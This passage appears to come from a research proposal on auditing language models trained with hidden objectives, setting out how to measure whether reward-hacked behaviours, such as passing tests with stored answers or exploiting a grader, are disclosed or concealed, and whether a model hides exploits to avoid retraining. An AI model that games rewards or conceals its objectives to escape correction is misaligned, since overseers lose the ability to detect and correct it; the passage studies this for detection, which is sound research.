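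The documents should be mixed with ordinary text to avoid the traces that Minder and colleagues found. In the reward-only copies, the reward must not depend on anything the model says about itself, and the researchers should check whether the model's written reasoning states the objective. If it often does, they need another set of copies trained without written reasoning. Otherwise a disclosure might repeat the rewarded reasoning, and the researchers couldn't tell whether reward alone was enough for the model to disclose its objective.

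Researchers should try each method with both a familiar flaw, such as tests that a program can pass by returning stored answers, and an arbitrary one, such as a grader that gives extra marks when a comment mentions a river. A narrator might guess the familiar flaw after reading about AI, but is very unlikely to guess the arbitrary one.

The researchers would sample every voice, using the same varied prompts for all copies and graders who don't know which copy wrote what. They would then train the assistant to conceal the behaviour and sample again. Before the concealment training, cᵥ should be close to zero, so the disclosure rate estimates e. Afterwards,

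cᵥ = 1 − rᵥ(after) / rᵥ(before)

shows how far concealment has reached each voice. If a copy discloses nothing even before the concealment training, the ratio is undefined, and the problem is that the model can't put its objective into words. Telling a rate of 11.4% from one of 1.2% takes only about 85 independent samples from each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most of the cost would be in training several copies of each kind, since two runs of the same procedure may turn out differently.

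| Result in the reward-only copies | What an auditor should conclude |
|---|---|
| Other voices disclose both flaws about as often as in the document-trained copies | Results from document-trained organisms carry over reasonably well |
| Other voices disclose the familiar flaw but not the arbitrary one | These methods can find misconduct that already has a name, but may miss new kinds |
| No voice discloses either flaw, even before concealment training | The model lacks a description, so the auditor has to rely on behavioural tests or internal activity |
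| Other voices disclose the flaws before concealment training but not after | Concealment spreads between voices even when no document described the objective |

Another set of copies could test whether a model conceals an objective when it has its own reason to do so. Instead of concealment training, these copies would get documents explaining that developers retrain any model whose exploits they discover, including exploits revealed in simulated user messages. A matched set would get similar documents in which discovery has no consequences. If only the copies given the retraining documents stopped disclosing their exploits in simulated user messages, that would be direct evidence that a model can protect an objective while writing as someone else.
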